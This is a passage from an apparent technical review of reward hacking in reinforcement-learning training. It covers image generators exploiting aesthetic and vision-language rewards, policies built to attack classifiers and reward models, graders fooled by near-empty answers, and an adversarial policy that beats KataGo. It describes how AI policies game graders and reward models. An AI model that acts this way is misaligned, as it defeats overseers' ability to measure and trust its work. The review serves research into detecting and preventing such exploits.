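Both papers trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to score higher on the LAION aesthetic predictor, a small model fitted to 176,000 human ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. The prompts were the names of 45 common animals. DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward evaluations, or about 1,100 per prompt. This result comes from a rerun, because the original reward code had a bug. Clark and colleagues state that DRaFT maximized the same score more than 200 times faster. That would be fewer than 250 reward evaluations if speed is counted that way.

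A similar method, AlignProp, gave a smaller ratio. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared it with DDPO using the same four GPUs and batch size. The reward was Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), a model trained on about 800,000 human choices between pictures. AlignProp reached a score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours.

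So the gradient reduced the computation needed by a factor of roughly 25 to 200. That is a large saving, but far smaller than the factor of d in the worst-case theory of zeroth-order optimization, which would be 16,384 if d is the size of the compressed picture. The comparison is rough because the theory covers convex functions and the methods also differed in other ways. Still, a trainer with a moderately larger compute budget can make up for the missing gradient.

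Having the reward's gradient doesn't guarantee a higher score. Black and colleagues tried universal guidance, which uses the gradient to adjust each picture as the generator makes it, without changing the generator's weights. For the prompt "wolf", it raised the aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.14, while DDPO reached 6.63 after 20,000 evaluations.

Sending the gradient through all 50 steps made AlignProp's generator produce the same picture for every prompt within two epochs, so Prabhudesai and colleagues instead stopped the backward pass after a random number of steps. Clark and colleagues found that the gradients exploded as the backward pass grew longer. The untrained model scored 0.270 on HPSv2. Training with the gradient passed through all 50 steps raised the score to 0.303, and passing it through only the last step raised it to 0.347.

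The two groups disagree about how many steps to use. Going from one step to ten raised AlignProp's score from 2.91 to 3.14 but slightly lowered DRaFT's, from 0.347 to 0.343. Differences like this make it hard to use any single speed-up as a measure of how much the gradient helps.

If a reward has no usable gradient, a trainer can fit a differentiable substitute to it. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes one such method, LaSRO. This approach resembles a transfer attack and likewise depends on how well the substitute matches the original.

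### Exploits found from scores alone

The clearest exploit in the DDPO experiments came from a reward for matching the prompt. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each picture, and a second program scored how closely the description matched the prompt. For prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number into the picture. One example shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA reported the written number, so the reward went up even though the picture had the wrong number of animals.

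Black and colleagues call this a typographic attack, a known way to fool models that connect pictures with text. Nobody gave the generator that trick or LLaVA's gradient. DRaFT couldn't have used this reward directly, because LLaVA's description consists of discrete tokens. Reinforcement learning can use such a reward, so it can also find flaws that a gradient method can't.

The exploit suits this kind of search. Badly spelled words were enough, so there were probably many partial successes along the way, each scoring slightly higher than the last. The exploit also works on many pictures, so rollouts for different prompts can reinforce it. Black and colleagues saw useful learning spread in the same way. The untrained generator never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", so that prompt alone offered almost no signal, but training on other animals and activities improved its results on that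 prompt.

A simpler reward gave higher scores to pictures that were harder to compress, as measured by the size of the JPEG file. DDPO first added sharp edges and fine noise, and eventually produced nothing but noise. DRaFT, using a differentiable version of the reward, also ended up producing pictures with strong fine texture that had lost much of their meaning, including an octopus with more than eight arms. With the aesthetic reward, DRaFT's pictures improved at first and then became nearly identical. Randomly switching off 95% of the units in the reward model didn't prevent this.

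Black and colleagues found a milder case when they trained on ImageReward, another model of human preferences, and checked the results with the aesthetic predictor. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 evaluations. They describe the effect as neither severe nor unreasonably fast. For their other examples, they hand-picked the last version of the generator before its pictures got worse.

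Even with the gradient, training a generator doesn't necessarily produce the faint noise of a classic image attack. Clark and colleagues used DRaFT to train Stable Diffusion to make pictures from the prompt "mouse" that a ResNet-50 classifier would label "cat". The animals mostly kept their mouse shape but gained visible cat-like textures. An attacker can change each pixel separately, whereas DRaFT could change only a small adapter in the image generator. The exploit seems to have depended at least as much on the generator as on the gradient.

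### Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO and their successors

Many newer generators use flow matching, which follows a fixed path from the starting noise to the finished picture. *Smart-GRPO* (2025) explains that this is awkward for reinforcement learning because the same noise always leads to the same picture, so the policy has little room to explore. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) solves the problem by adding noise at each step, which makes the path random. It also saves time by using fewer denoising steps during training.

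*DanceGRPO* (2025) trains diffusion and flow models, and it works for video as well as images. All images in a group start from the same noise, so differences in reward come from the noise added later. If there are several rewards, it normalizes each one within the group before adding them up. It updates the policy on a random subset of the denoising steps.

The flaws depend on what the reward measures. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that rewards based on human preferences lead generators to repeat certain styles, colors and layouts. Rewards that a program can verify, such as a reward for including the requested objects, cause worse damage and can do so very early in training. Backgrounds disappear or become simpler, and the same structures recur. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar result for Flow-GRPO with a reward for legible text.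 When asked for a storefront with a word on it, the generator produced noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds.

These are cases of edge instantiation, because a program that reads the text on a sign doesn't score the street behind it. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) describes the loss of variety among pictures as one of the most serious effects.

Researchers have proposed several causes:

- *GRPO-Guard* (2025) blames the clipping. In flow models, the ratios between new and old probabilities tend to fall below their expected values, so the upper limit rarely restrains changes that favor high-scoring pictures. Correcting the ratios reduces the problem, but the paper acknowledges that this can't remove hacking caused by the reward model itself.
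- *Explore or Converge?* (2026) blames the use of one final reward for every denoising step. That can't be the whole cause, because DRaFT's pictures also collapsed when the gradient passed through only the last step.
- He and colleagues blame rewards that are wrong for particular pictures, and use this to decide where a KL penalty should apply.

Their argument starts from the policy that would be optimal under a KL penalty of strength β. For two pictures x₁ and x₂, its probabilities satisfy

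p(x₁)/p(x₂) = [π_ref(x₁)/π_ref(x₂)] exp([R(x₁) − R(x₂)]/β),

where π_ref is the reference model and R the reward used in training. Suppose x₁ is an exploit that the reference model produces a thousand times less often than the good picture x₂. If the exploit scores 0.5 higher and β is 0.05, the exponential factor is about 22,000, and the optimal policy produces the exploit 22 times as often as the good picture. A larger β would prevent this, but it would also hold back pictures that deserve their high scores.

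GARDO therefore applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of pictures whose rewards look least trustworthy. To find them, it ranks the pictures in a batch by the training reward and by two other reward models, then picks those that rank much higher under the training reward. It also replaces the reference model from time to time, as DeepSeek did, and gives extra weight to good pictures that differ from the rest. According to He and colleagues, the method reduces reward hacking without slowing learning. However, the check would miss a flaw that all three reward models share.

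A uniform KL penalty also helps. In *Flow-GRPO*, it greatly reduced reward hacking but required longer training, and some prompts still produced exploits. Clark and colleagues instead shrank DRaFT's adapter weights after training, which moves the generator part of the way back to its original state. When they trained on HPSv2 and tested on PickScore, a second model of human preferences, this worked better than either a KL penalty or stopping early.

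Training on several rewards at once makes it harder to raise one by ruining what another measures. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* takes this approach. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) highlights DDRL, which uses a dataset to keep the generator from drifting. Its developers tested it with more than a million GPU-hours of experiments and 10,000 human evaluations. That much testing suggests that reward hacking is still a practical problem for image generators trained from scores alone.

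### The missing comparison at equal reward

A faster optimizer may reach the same flaws sooner without finding worse ones. Testing this would require training a generator with the reward's gradient and another without it until both reach the same reward, then comparing their images. No published study appears to have done this. Comparisons of AlignProp and DDPO at equal reward measured only speed.

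Prabhudesai and colleagues asked people to compare pictures from AlignProp and DDPO. The raters preferred the quality of AlignProp's pictures 82.4% of the time and found them more faithful to the prompt 63.6% of the time. But AlignProp had also earned much more reward, with an HPSv2 score of 3.30 on the training prompts compared with 2.87 for DDPO. This shows that using the gradient hadn't ruined the pictures at that stage, and that people still preferred pictures from the method that had earned more reward.

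The closest test holds the training budget equal instead. Tighkhorshid and colleagues trained image generators to work in fewer steps, going from 256 to 8 on small ImageNet pictures and from 50 to 5 with Stable Diffusion on COCO, a set of captioned photographs. The reward measured how similar each picture was to the one the original, slower generator made from the same noise. One version of the reward judged similarity with a single image-recognition network, CLIP, and the other with four networks. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated pictures are more like real ones.

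| Pictures and reward | Before training | With the reward's gradient | From scores alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP | 35.0 | 21.7 ± 1.3 | 18.8 ± 2.0 |
| ImageNet, four networks | 35.0 | 19.8 ± 0.2 | 18.6 ± 1.6 |
| COCO, CLIP | 31.5 | 31.8 ± 0.2 | 27.4 ± 0.8 |
| COCO, four networks | 31.5 | 29.6 ± 0.6 | 26.4 ± 0.8 |

Reinforcement learning gave better pictures in all four comparisons, although the difference in the second was smaller than the variation between runs. Tighkhorshid and colleagues suggest that one reason is that the gradient method follows every slope of the reward exactly, including those that raise the score without improving the picture, while reinforcement learning follows them only on average, with noise blurring the details.

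The experiment can't confirm this, because the table reports picture quality but not the reward each method reached. With CLIP on COCO, the gradient method barely changed the FID. It might have exploited CLIP or learned very little. The gradient method also used a shortened backward pass to fit in the GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory, added no noise between steps, and had a learning rate a third as large on ImageNet.

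The score-only method was also vulnerable to exploits. When Tighkhorshid and colleagues continued one of the COCO runs beyond its planned 20 epochs, regular artifacts appeared in the pictures by epoch 35. At 16 rollouts per epoch, that is only about 560 rollouts, or 3.5 for each of the 160 training prompts, so any flaw involved had to be common to many prompts. Some of the damage may have occurred without a search, because the reward networks were insensitive to certain changes to a picture and the generator could drift in those directions without losing reward. The reward stayed high or kept rising while the pictures got worse, so the researchers used FID on separate examples to decide when to stop.

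Hacking also set in later on the 64-by-64 ImageNet pictures than on the 512-by-512 ones, the opposite of what we would expect if high dimension protected a reward from score-only training. The two experiments used different generators, so this is weak evidence against that idea.

The older comparison between DDPO and DRaFT has even more differences besides the gradient:

| | DDPO | DRaFT, small runs |
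|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | The whole denoising network | A rank-8 adapter |
| Noise after the start | Added at every step | None |
| Steps used for the gradient | All 50 | All 50 or only the last few |
| Pictures per update | 64 | 4 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0004 |

Memory limits explain some of these choices. Backpropagating through all 50 of Stable Diffusion's denoising steps would take about a terabyte of memory. Prabhudesai and colleagues reduced this to 15 gigabytes by training a small adapter and recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. DDPO can process one step at a time, so it doesn't need to hold all 50 in memory.

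In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) treat reward hacking under gradient training as an adversarial attack. They measure a reward's sharpness around an image by how far the score falls after a small change in the worst direction. During a DRaFT run on HPSv2, sharper rewards went with lower scores from two other preference models, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. Sharpness and the scores may both simply have changed as training went on, so the correlations don't prove that sharpness caused the decline.

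Kim and Sim's remedy for reward hacking gives more direct evidence. Before computing the gradient, they move the picture a short distance in the direction that lowers its reward fastest, and they make a similar change to the generator's weights. A picture then gets a high reward only if its near neighbors do too. They found that each change reduced reward hacking and that the two worked better together.

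Reinforcement learning has a weaker version of this protection because its noise averages the reward over nearby pictures. But in 16,384 dimensions, random noise typically moves a picture along the worst direction by only 1/128 of the noise's length. The averaging can smooth out a very narrow peak in the reward, but it does little against a broad flaw such as LLaVA's reliance on written numbers. A trainer could also add the same noise while using the gradient, so any protection it gives doesn't depend on withholding the gradient.

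## Policies that learned to exploit a classifier, a reward model or an opponent

The exploits in the image-generator experiments appeared while researchers were trying to make better pictures. Other researchers have trained policies to find exploits on purpose. When such a policy succeeds, it shows that rewards can move a policy's weights toward adversarial inputs. Only ordinary training runs can show whether this also happens when nobody intends it.

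### A policy that attacks image classifiers

Square Attack starts afresh on every picture and carries nothing over from the last one. Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Agents*, used PPO to train a policy that gets better with practice. Their target was a ResNet-50 classifier that labels CIFAR-10's small pictures with 95.7% accuracy. The attack repeats four steps:

1. The policy receives the current picture, its correct label and the classifier's scores for all the labels.
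2. The policy picks three of the picture's 3,072 numbers and changes each by at most 0.01.
3. The attacker queries the classifier with the changed picture. If the correct label's lead over the next-best label has shrunk, the change stays. If not, the attacker undoes it.
4. The policy receives a reward equal to the amount by which the lead shrank.

The attack ends when the label changes or the policy runs out of steps. The rewards for a successful attack add up to the initial lead, however many steps the attack takes. Training favors faster attacks only because it discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so a gain made 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much.

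This version keeps the ℓ2 change within 0.5. A second version sets no limit but subtracts any growth in the ℓ2 change from the reward. Domico and colleagues trained both versions on one set of 5,000 pictures and tested them on another. The table shows the results on the test pictures. Square Attack doesn't learn, so its figures come from the training pictures.

| Attack | Success rate | Median queries | Average ℓ2 change |
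|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy, fixed limit | 75% | 515 | 0.36 |
| Trained policy, penalty instead of a limit | 85% | 647 | 0.42 |
| Square Attack | 69% | 784 | 0.43 |

Both policies did about as well on new images as on training images, so they had not merely memorized noise patterns for particular images. The comparison with Square Attack is less certain because Square Attack had tighter ℓ2 limits (0.40 and 0.45) than the policy (0.5).

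Much of the attack's success came from the rule that keeps only helpful changes. With untrained policies, which propose changes at random, the two versions succeeded on 59% and 61% of pictures, with medians of 1,001 and 961 queries. The attack is therefore a random search, and training improved its proposal distribution.

That improvement probably took about five million queries per policy, and somewhat more if failed attacks ran longer. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, with one picture each, and the median successful attack fell from 1,279 queries at the start to 831 at the end. On a new picture, the fixed-limit policy uses about 270 fewer queries than Square Attack, so an attacker would need nearly 19,000 new pictures to offset the queries used in training. If the attacker also wanted to alter the training pictures, Square Attack would have used about 3.9 million queries on those, and the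 policy would need only roughly 4,000 new pictures to offset the difference.

The policy never had the classifier's gradient, but it had more feedback than a language model usually gets in training. It received a reward after every query, often hundreds per picture, and could read the classifier's scores before choosing its next change. It kept querying the classifier during each attack and did not learn to produce an adversarial picture in one attempt. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) also treats a score-based attack as a sequence of decisions that reinforcement learning can improve.

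### A policy rewarded for dividing two reward models

A policy that attacks a reward model for text has to find answers that are bad but score highly. Rewarding it for the high score alone would not single these out, because good answers score highly too. Bukharin and colleagues therefore brought in a second reward model. Their policy, which started as the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, earned

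R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and R₁(x, y) − C otherwise.

Here R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ is the score from the second reward model, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold T(x) is the average R₁ score of the original model's answers to the same prompt, and C is a constant chosen so that an answer below the threshold always receives a lower reward than one above it.

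The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. With λ = 10, an answer that scores +2 on both reward models gets a reward of 2 − 20 = −18, while one that scores +1 on the target and −2 on the second model gets 1 + 20 = 21. Once an answer passes the threshold, the policy can therefore raise its reward most by lowering the second model's score.

Training used only this one number per answer, with no gradient from either reward model. The training method was RLOO, a policy-gradient method whose baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. A run took about 12 hours on 16 GPUs, the same as ordinary policy training.

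For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues trained an ordinary policy on the target's score alone, deliberately running it for 240 steps, three times as many as gave the best results. They also tried TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms. Four people then judged 50 examples from each method. An attack succeeded if the judges reversed the target's ranking of two answers.

| Reward model | Policy built to attack | Ordinary policy, trained too long | TextFooler |
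|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | 18% |

The attack policy found a different flaw in each reward model, and each flaw appeared across many prompts. Skywork's model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron's did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the largest model overrated answers without punctuation. The attacks on Skywork's model had only a weak effect on other reward models, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other.

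The attack's success depended heavily on the form of the reward in a further experiment, which used a third reward model instead of people as the gold standard. An attack counted as successful only if its answer scored above average on the target and in roughly the bottom 5% on the gold standard. The full method succeeded on 92.9% of the training prompts. The rate fell to 16.4% when the two reward models had equal weights (λ = 1), and to zero without the threshold. The ordinary policy, trained too long, succeeded on 2.9%.

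A policy-gradient method that sees only a scalar can therefore find bad text that scores highly, provided the scalar distinguishes bad text from good. An ordinary reward doesn't make that distinction, so training on it produces an exploit rather than an honest improvement only if the exploit scores higher or is easier to reach. Bukharin and colleagues found that the policy trained on an ordinary reward often still wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. This is some of the better evidence for the reassuring argument, though their run was short, at 240 steps compared with the 10,400 that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

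Bukharin and colleagues used the same attacks to repair reward models. They added about 1,000 comparisons to the training data, each pairing a rejected adversarial answer with a preferred, good ordinary answer, and retrained the models from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. Their best results were only slightly better, so the benefit was mainly protection against reward hacking. Adding more than about 1,000 comparisons made the results worse, probably because the adversarial answers were too similar.

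The full repair procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary training, and it misses any bad answer that both reward models overrate. Penalizing an ordinary policy whenever two reward models disagree might take less computation, but small disagreements are mostly noise. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality on ordinary answers (−0.05). On answers from the attack policy, the correlation was −0.70, so large disagreements are a good sign of an exploit.

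### Ordinary training that found a flaw

Zhao and colleagues produced an attack unintentionally while training a policy to answer questions, with Qwen2.5-72B checking each answer against a reference solution. The run collapsed, with answers shrinking to fewer than 30 tokens and the policy moving far from the original model. The policy had learned to write only a generic opening introducing a solution. The grader consistently rewarded these openings although they contained no reasoning or answer.

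This exploit was probably easy to find, because many ordinary solutions begin with such a phrase, and the policy only had to become more likely to stop there. If the grader accepted an empty opening on two thirds of the questions, a policy that solves only half of them would also get a higher average reward from the opening than from real solutions. In that case, one bit of reward per rollout is enough to reinforce the exploit.

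After the collapse, Zhao and colleagues tested ten near-empty answers, some only a punctuation mark, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often each grader accepted them, on average and for the worst combination of answer and question set. The last column shows how well each grader agreed with people on 500 ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

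| Grader | Average acceptance | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | not tested |
| OpenAI's o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not tested |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B judged ordinary answers almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted near-empty ones more than four times as often. A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence about what a policy could exploit. Acceptance rates also varied with the question set. Claude 4 accepted the word "Solution" as an answer less than 1% of the time on questions from many subjects, but 32% of the time on a set of high-school competition mathematics.

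Asking the grader to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably help. It lowered average acceptance from 67% to 51% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 13% to 40% for the 7-billion-parameter version. As with repeated queries to a noisy classifier, voting removes random errors but not consistent ones. Hiding the question from the grader, so that it only compared the answer with the reference, worked much better for mathematics. On GSM8K, it reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance from 88% to zero. But in many other subjects, the grader needs the question to judge fairly.

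The last grader in the table, Master-RM-7B, is the researchers' own fix. They took 20,000 solutions written by a language model, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled these fragments as wrong. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the fragments together with 160,000 ordinary examples. None of the ten test answers appeared in the fragments, so the grader had learned to reject this kind of answer in general. The test did not include other kinds of exploits, such as phrases that belong at the end of a solution.

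*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports similar reward hacking in other training runs, with a 7-billion-parameter policy and with a grader trained specifically to check answers. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) states that, as a general rule, errors in a grader become part of the policy's behavior.

A better grader can also lead a policy to a stronger exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) studied tasks whose answers a program cannot check. Graders that reasoned before giving a verdict produced better policies than those that did not, according to a "gold-standard" judge. But with enough training, a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B found adversarial patterns that also fooled stronger models, including GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b. Its high marks from a strong judge are therefore weak evidence that its answers were good. Unlike most of the flaws that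 Bukharin and colleagues found, these patterns worked on several judges.

An imperfect grader does not always lead to such failures. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained policies on health questions with 12 graders of varying quality and concludes that this kind of training is robust to erroneous rewards. The paper did not test specifically for reward hacking, but in the saved answers from its legal and financial tasks, the average length rose from about 1,900 tokens (legal) and 2,400 tokens (financial) to about 4,900, just below the limit of 5,000. By the end of training, between 35% and 96% of answers reached the limit and were cut off.

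The drift occurred with every grader used on those tasks, so a flaw in just one grader cannot explain it. The graders' shared preference for long answers might explain it, or the training setup, which had no effective KL penalty. The clearest failure with a single grader involved the smallest policy, which had 1.7 billion weights. These runs show that a policy can find a serious flaw without being directed to it. They don't show how often this happens, because researchers have more reason to write about a collapse than about an uneventful run.

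### Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

A reward model learns from comparisons between answers that an earlier policy wrote. As training changes the policy, its answers become less like the ones in those comparisons. One remedy is to collect new comparisons of the latest policy's answers, train a new reward model, and train the policy again. If the policy has learned to pad its answers, for example, the new comparisons will include padded answers, and the annotators can mark them down.

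*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how well this works over four rounds. The setup did not direct the policy toward flaws. The policy had 410 million weights and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion weights replaced human annotators and supplied the gold score. In each round, it compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps on the new, smaller reward model.

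In the first round, the gold score fell below zero as the policy moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that had moved just as far kept a positive gold score, and the gap between the two scores had narrowed. The gains leveled off after about three rounds, and a small amount of reward hacking remained in every variant the researchers tried.

The best variant trained each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from its original weights each round. Using only the newest comparisons, or a sample of the old and new ones, helped less. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, although combining them worked better with larger reward models.

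Restarting the policy mattered because a policy that has already learned an exploit may keep it even after the reward model is repaired. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it hacked the reward again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then its outputs had become less varied, so it had few alternatives to learn from.

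All these models are tiny by current standards. The simulated annotator is also correct by definition, whereas human annotators can be fooled, and every new reward model would learn their mistakes. Retraining fixes only flaws that the policy has already found. The attack policy that Bukharin and colleagues built searches for flaws before ordinary training finds them, so the two approaches are complementary.

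### Beating a superhuman Go program

A policy can also learn to exploit flaws in an opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained policies to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which had learned mainly by playing against itself. In ordinary self-play, both players keep improving, and each learns to counter the other's tricks. Here only the attacker learned, while KataGo's weights stayed fixed, so any trick that worked once would keep working. A policy that trains on a fixed reward model is in a similar position.

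The attacker started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against the full KataGo program. So Wang and colleagues had it play early, weaker versions first and moved it to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

Their first policy trained for 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, meaning without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in those positions, the policy lost all its next 1,000 games.

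They then trained a second policy against the version with this rule, using 2,223 GPU-days, or about 14% of KataGo's training computation. It learned to let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then to capture the whole group. The table shows its results. Visits are the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

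| Opponent | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with the passing rule | No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| KataGo with the passing rule | 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| KataGo | 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| KataGo | 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| KataGo | 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Human amateurs could beat the attacker, so it was not simply a better Go player than KataGo. In the games the attacker won, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search lowered the attacker's win rate but did not remove the flaw. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

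This result is weaker evidence about scalar rewards than the win rate suggests, because the attacker had much more to learn from than wins and losses. Wang and colleagues had no access to KataGo's weights, but they could run its network on any position. While choosing a move, the attacker searched through possible continuations and used KataGo's network to predict the replies, so it could test a trap many times before playing it. The attacker was also trained to predict other things, such as which player would own each point on the board. It could learn from these predictions even in games it lost, which mattered early on, when it lost nearly every game.

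Using the exploit required much less access than finding it. Without further training, the policy won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A Go expert on the team studied the game records, learned the technique and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The flaw was thus a general weakness that a person could understand, unlike the faint noise that fools an image classifier on one photograph.

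KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the trap was already under way. The attacker's win rate dropped steadily, and it lost all 50 games against a later network that used 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against networks with this defense. It won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000, using a slightly different form of the same trap. Each gain in win rate took more computation than it had against the undefended program, so the researchers think much more defensive training could eventually make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of computation.

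## What a policy's search can and cannot reach

A query attacker may submit any input within the perturbation budget, even one that nobody would produce by accident. A policy receives rewards only for outputs it samples, so training can't reinforce an exploit until the policy has produced it. Many flaws that a query attack would find in a reward may therefore never matter in training. The number depends on how rare the flaws are and on several features of training that narrow or widen the search.

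### How often an exploit turns up

If an exploit has probability p per rollout, N rollouts should contain it about p × N times. An exploit with p = 1 in 10,000 should appear about ten times in 100,000 rollouts, and the chance that it never appears is about 1 in 22,000. The last column of the table uses the length of the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run.

| Probability per rollout | Expected number in 100,000 rollouts | Expected number in 5.3 million |
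|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 530 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻²⁵ | 5 × 10⁻²⁴ |

These counts assume the exploit works on every prompt. If it works on just one of DeepSeek's questions, only about 26 rollouts count, and an exploit with a one-in-10,000 chance per rollout has a 0.3% chance of appearing.

When a rare exploit does appear, GRPO reinforces it strongly. If it's the only success in a group of 16 rollouts, its normalized reward is √15, or about 3.9, while each success in an evenly divided group gets 1. But one success doesn't make the exploit common. Suppose each success raises its odds by 10%. Starting from one in 10,000 rollouts, the exploit needs about 74 successes to reach one in ten. The first takes 10,000 rollouts on average, the second takes about 9,100, and all 74 take about 110,000. The first seven account for about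 half of those rollouts, so an exploit can stay rare for a long time and then become common quickly. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a similar "rich-get-richer" effect in simulations, where later learning moves toward a high-reward action once the policy has tried it.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting probability matters. They rewarded language models only for writing one particular movie quote in full. Qwen2-7B, which wrote it about 3.5% of the time before training, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Models learned the quote quickly if the researchers had first trained them to write it more often, and never learned it if the researchers had first trained them to avoid it.

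Qwen3-1.7B, which started with a success rate of about 0.5%, also failed. Clay and colleagues attribute this to the low chance of hitting the quote, but at that rate 1,000 rollouts should have contained about five successes. Unless the run was very short, those few successes must also have been too weak for the policy to learn from. The two models also differ in size, so these results don't establish a general threshold between 0.5% and 3.5%.

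Other evidence suggests that training usually stays close to what a model could already do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the changes inside trained models were small and concentrated in features related to formatting. Steering those features directly recovered around 80% of the gain from training. Researchers still disagree about whether longer training can take a model further.

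### Selection among the outputs a policy already produces

An equation from evolutionary biology describes how any behavior spreads during this process. Let s be a score for how strongly an output shows some trait, such as agreeing with the user, and let T be the policy's average score. After an update, each output's probability is ω times what it was. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that for a trait visible in the text itself, T changes by

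ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

This is a form of the Price equation. If 1% of outputs contain an exploit and an update makes those outputs 1.5 times as likely, the share rises by half a percentage point. If the share is 10⁻³⁰, the same update raises it by 5 × 10⁻³¹. Soubki and colleagues confirmed, in a small policy that chose among 16 fixed actions for each prompt, that a trait became more common when it was correlated with reward but could not do so if no action had it.

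Training can amplify a trait that the reward doesn't directly favor. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic problems that came with a hint from the user, and rewarded only correct answers. When at least half of the hints in training were correct, the models followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. Following hints is an effective strategy in such training for a model that can't do the arithmetic, because it gives an average reward of at least 0.5, compared with 0.25 for guessing among four options. Each run used only 12,800 rollouts. The search for this flaw is short when a policy already follows hints often, because training can amplify the existing behavior.

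The equation allows an output's probability to rise even if the output has never appeared in a rollout. A neural network's outputs share weights, so reinforcing one answer also makes similar answers more likely, unlike in a table of separate probabilities, where reinforcing one action provides no information about another. Generalization can therefore help the policy find an exploit, but only if a related output has already earned a reward.

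### Exploits that pay in parts

An exploit with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ might consist of ten unusual tokens, each with a probability of one in 1,000. No feasible amount of training will find it if only the complete string earns extra reward. But if each token adds some reward by itself, the policy can learn them one at a time, so the waiting times add up instead of multiplying. If each sighting raises a token's probability by 10%, the token takes about 11,000 rollouts to become common. All ten then take about 110,000, the same as the one-in-10,000 exploit.

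Clay and colleagues used this principle to help their models learn. In the quote task, they gave more partial credit when fewer insertions, deletions and replacements were needed to turn the model's answer into the target. For a math competition problem, a language model gave partial credit for reaching any of five intermediate results. They conclude that a sufficiently dense and correct reward can teach behaviors that the original model almost never produced.

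They built these rewards to lead to a known target, but nobody designs a path to an exploit. Such a path can still exist by accident, as it probably did for the image generator that wrote badly spelled numbers into its pictures. But some exploits lie beyond a region of low reward. The reward model in the graduate-student example scored one string of gibberish very highly but gave random strings far lower scores than ordinary answers. A policy that already writes good answers would probably lose reward if it started mixing in random tokens, long before it reached the rare strings that score higher. A query attacker can instead start from random strings and look for changes that raise the score.

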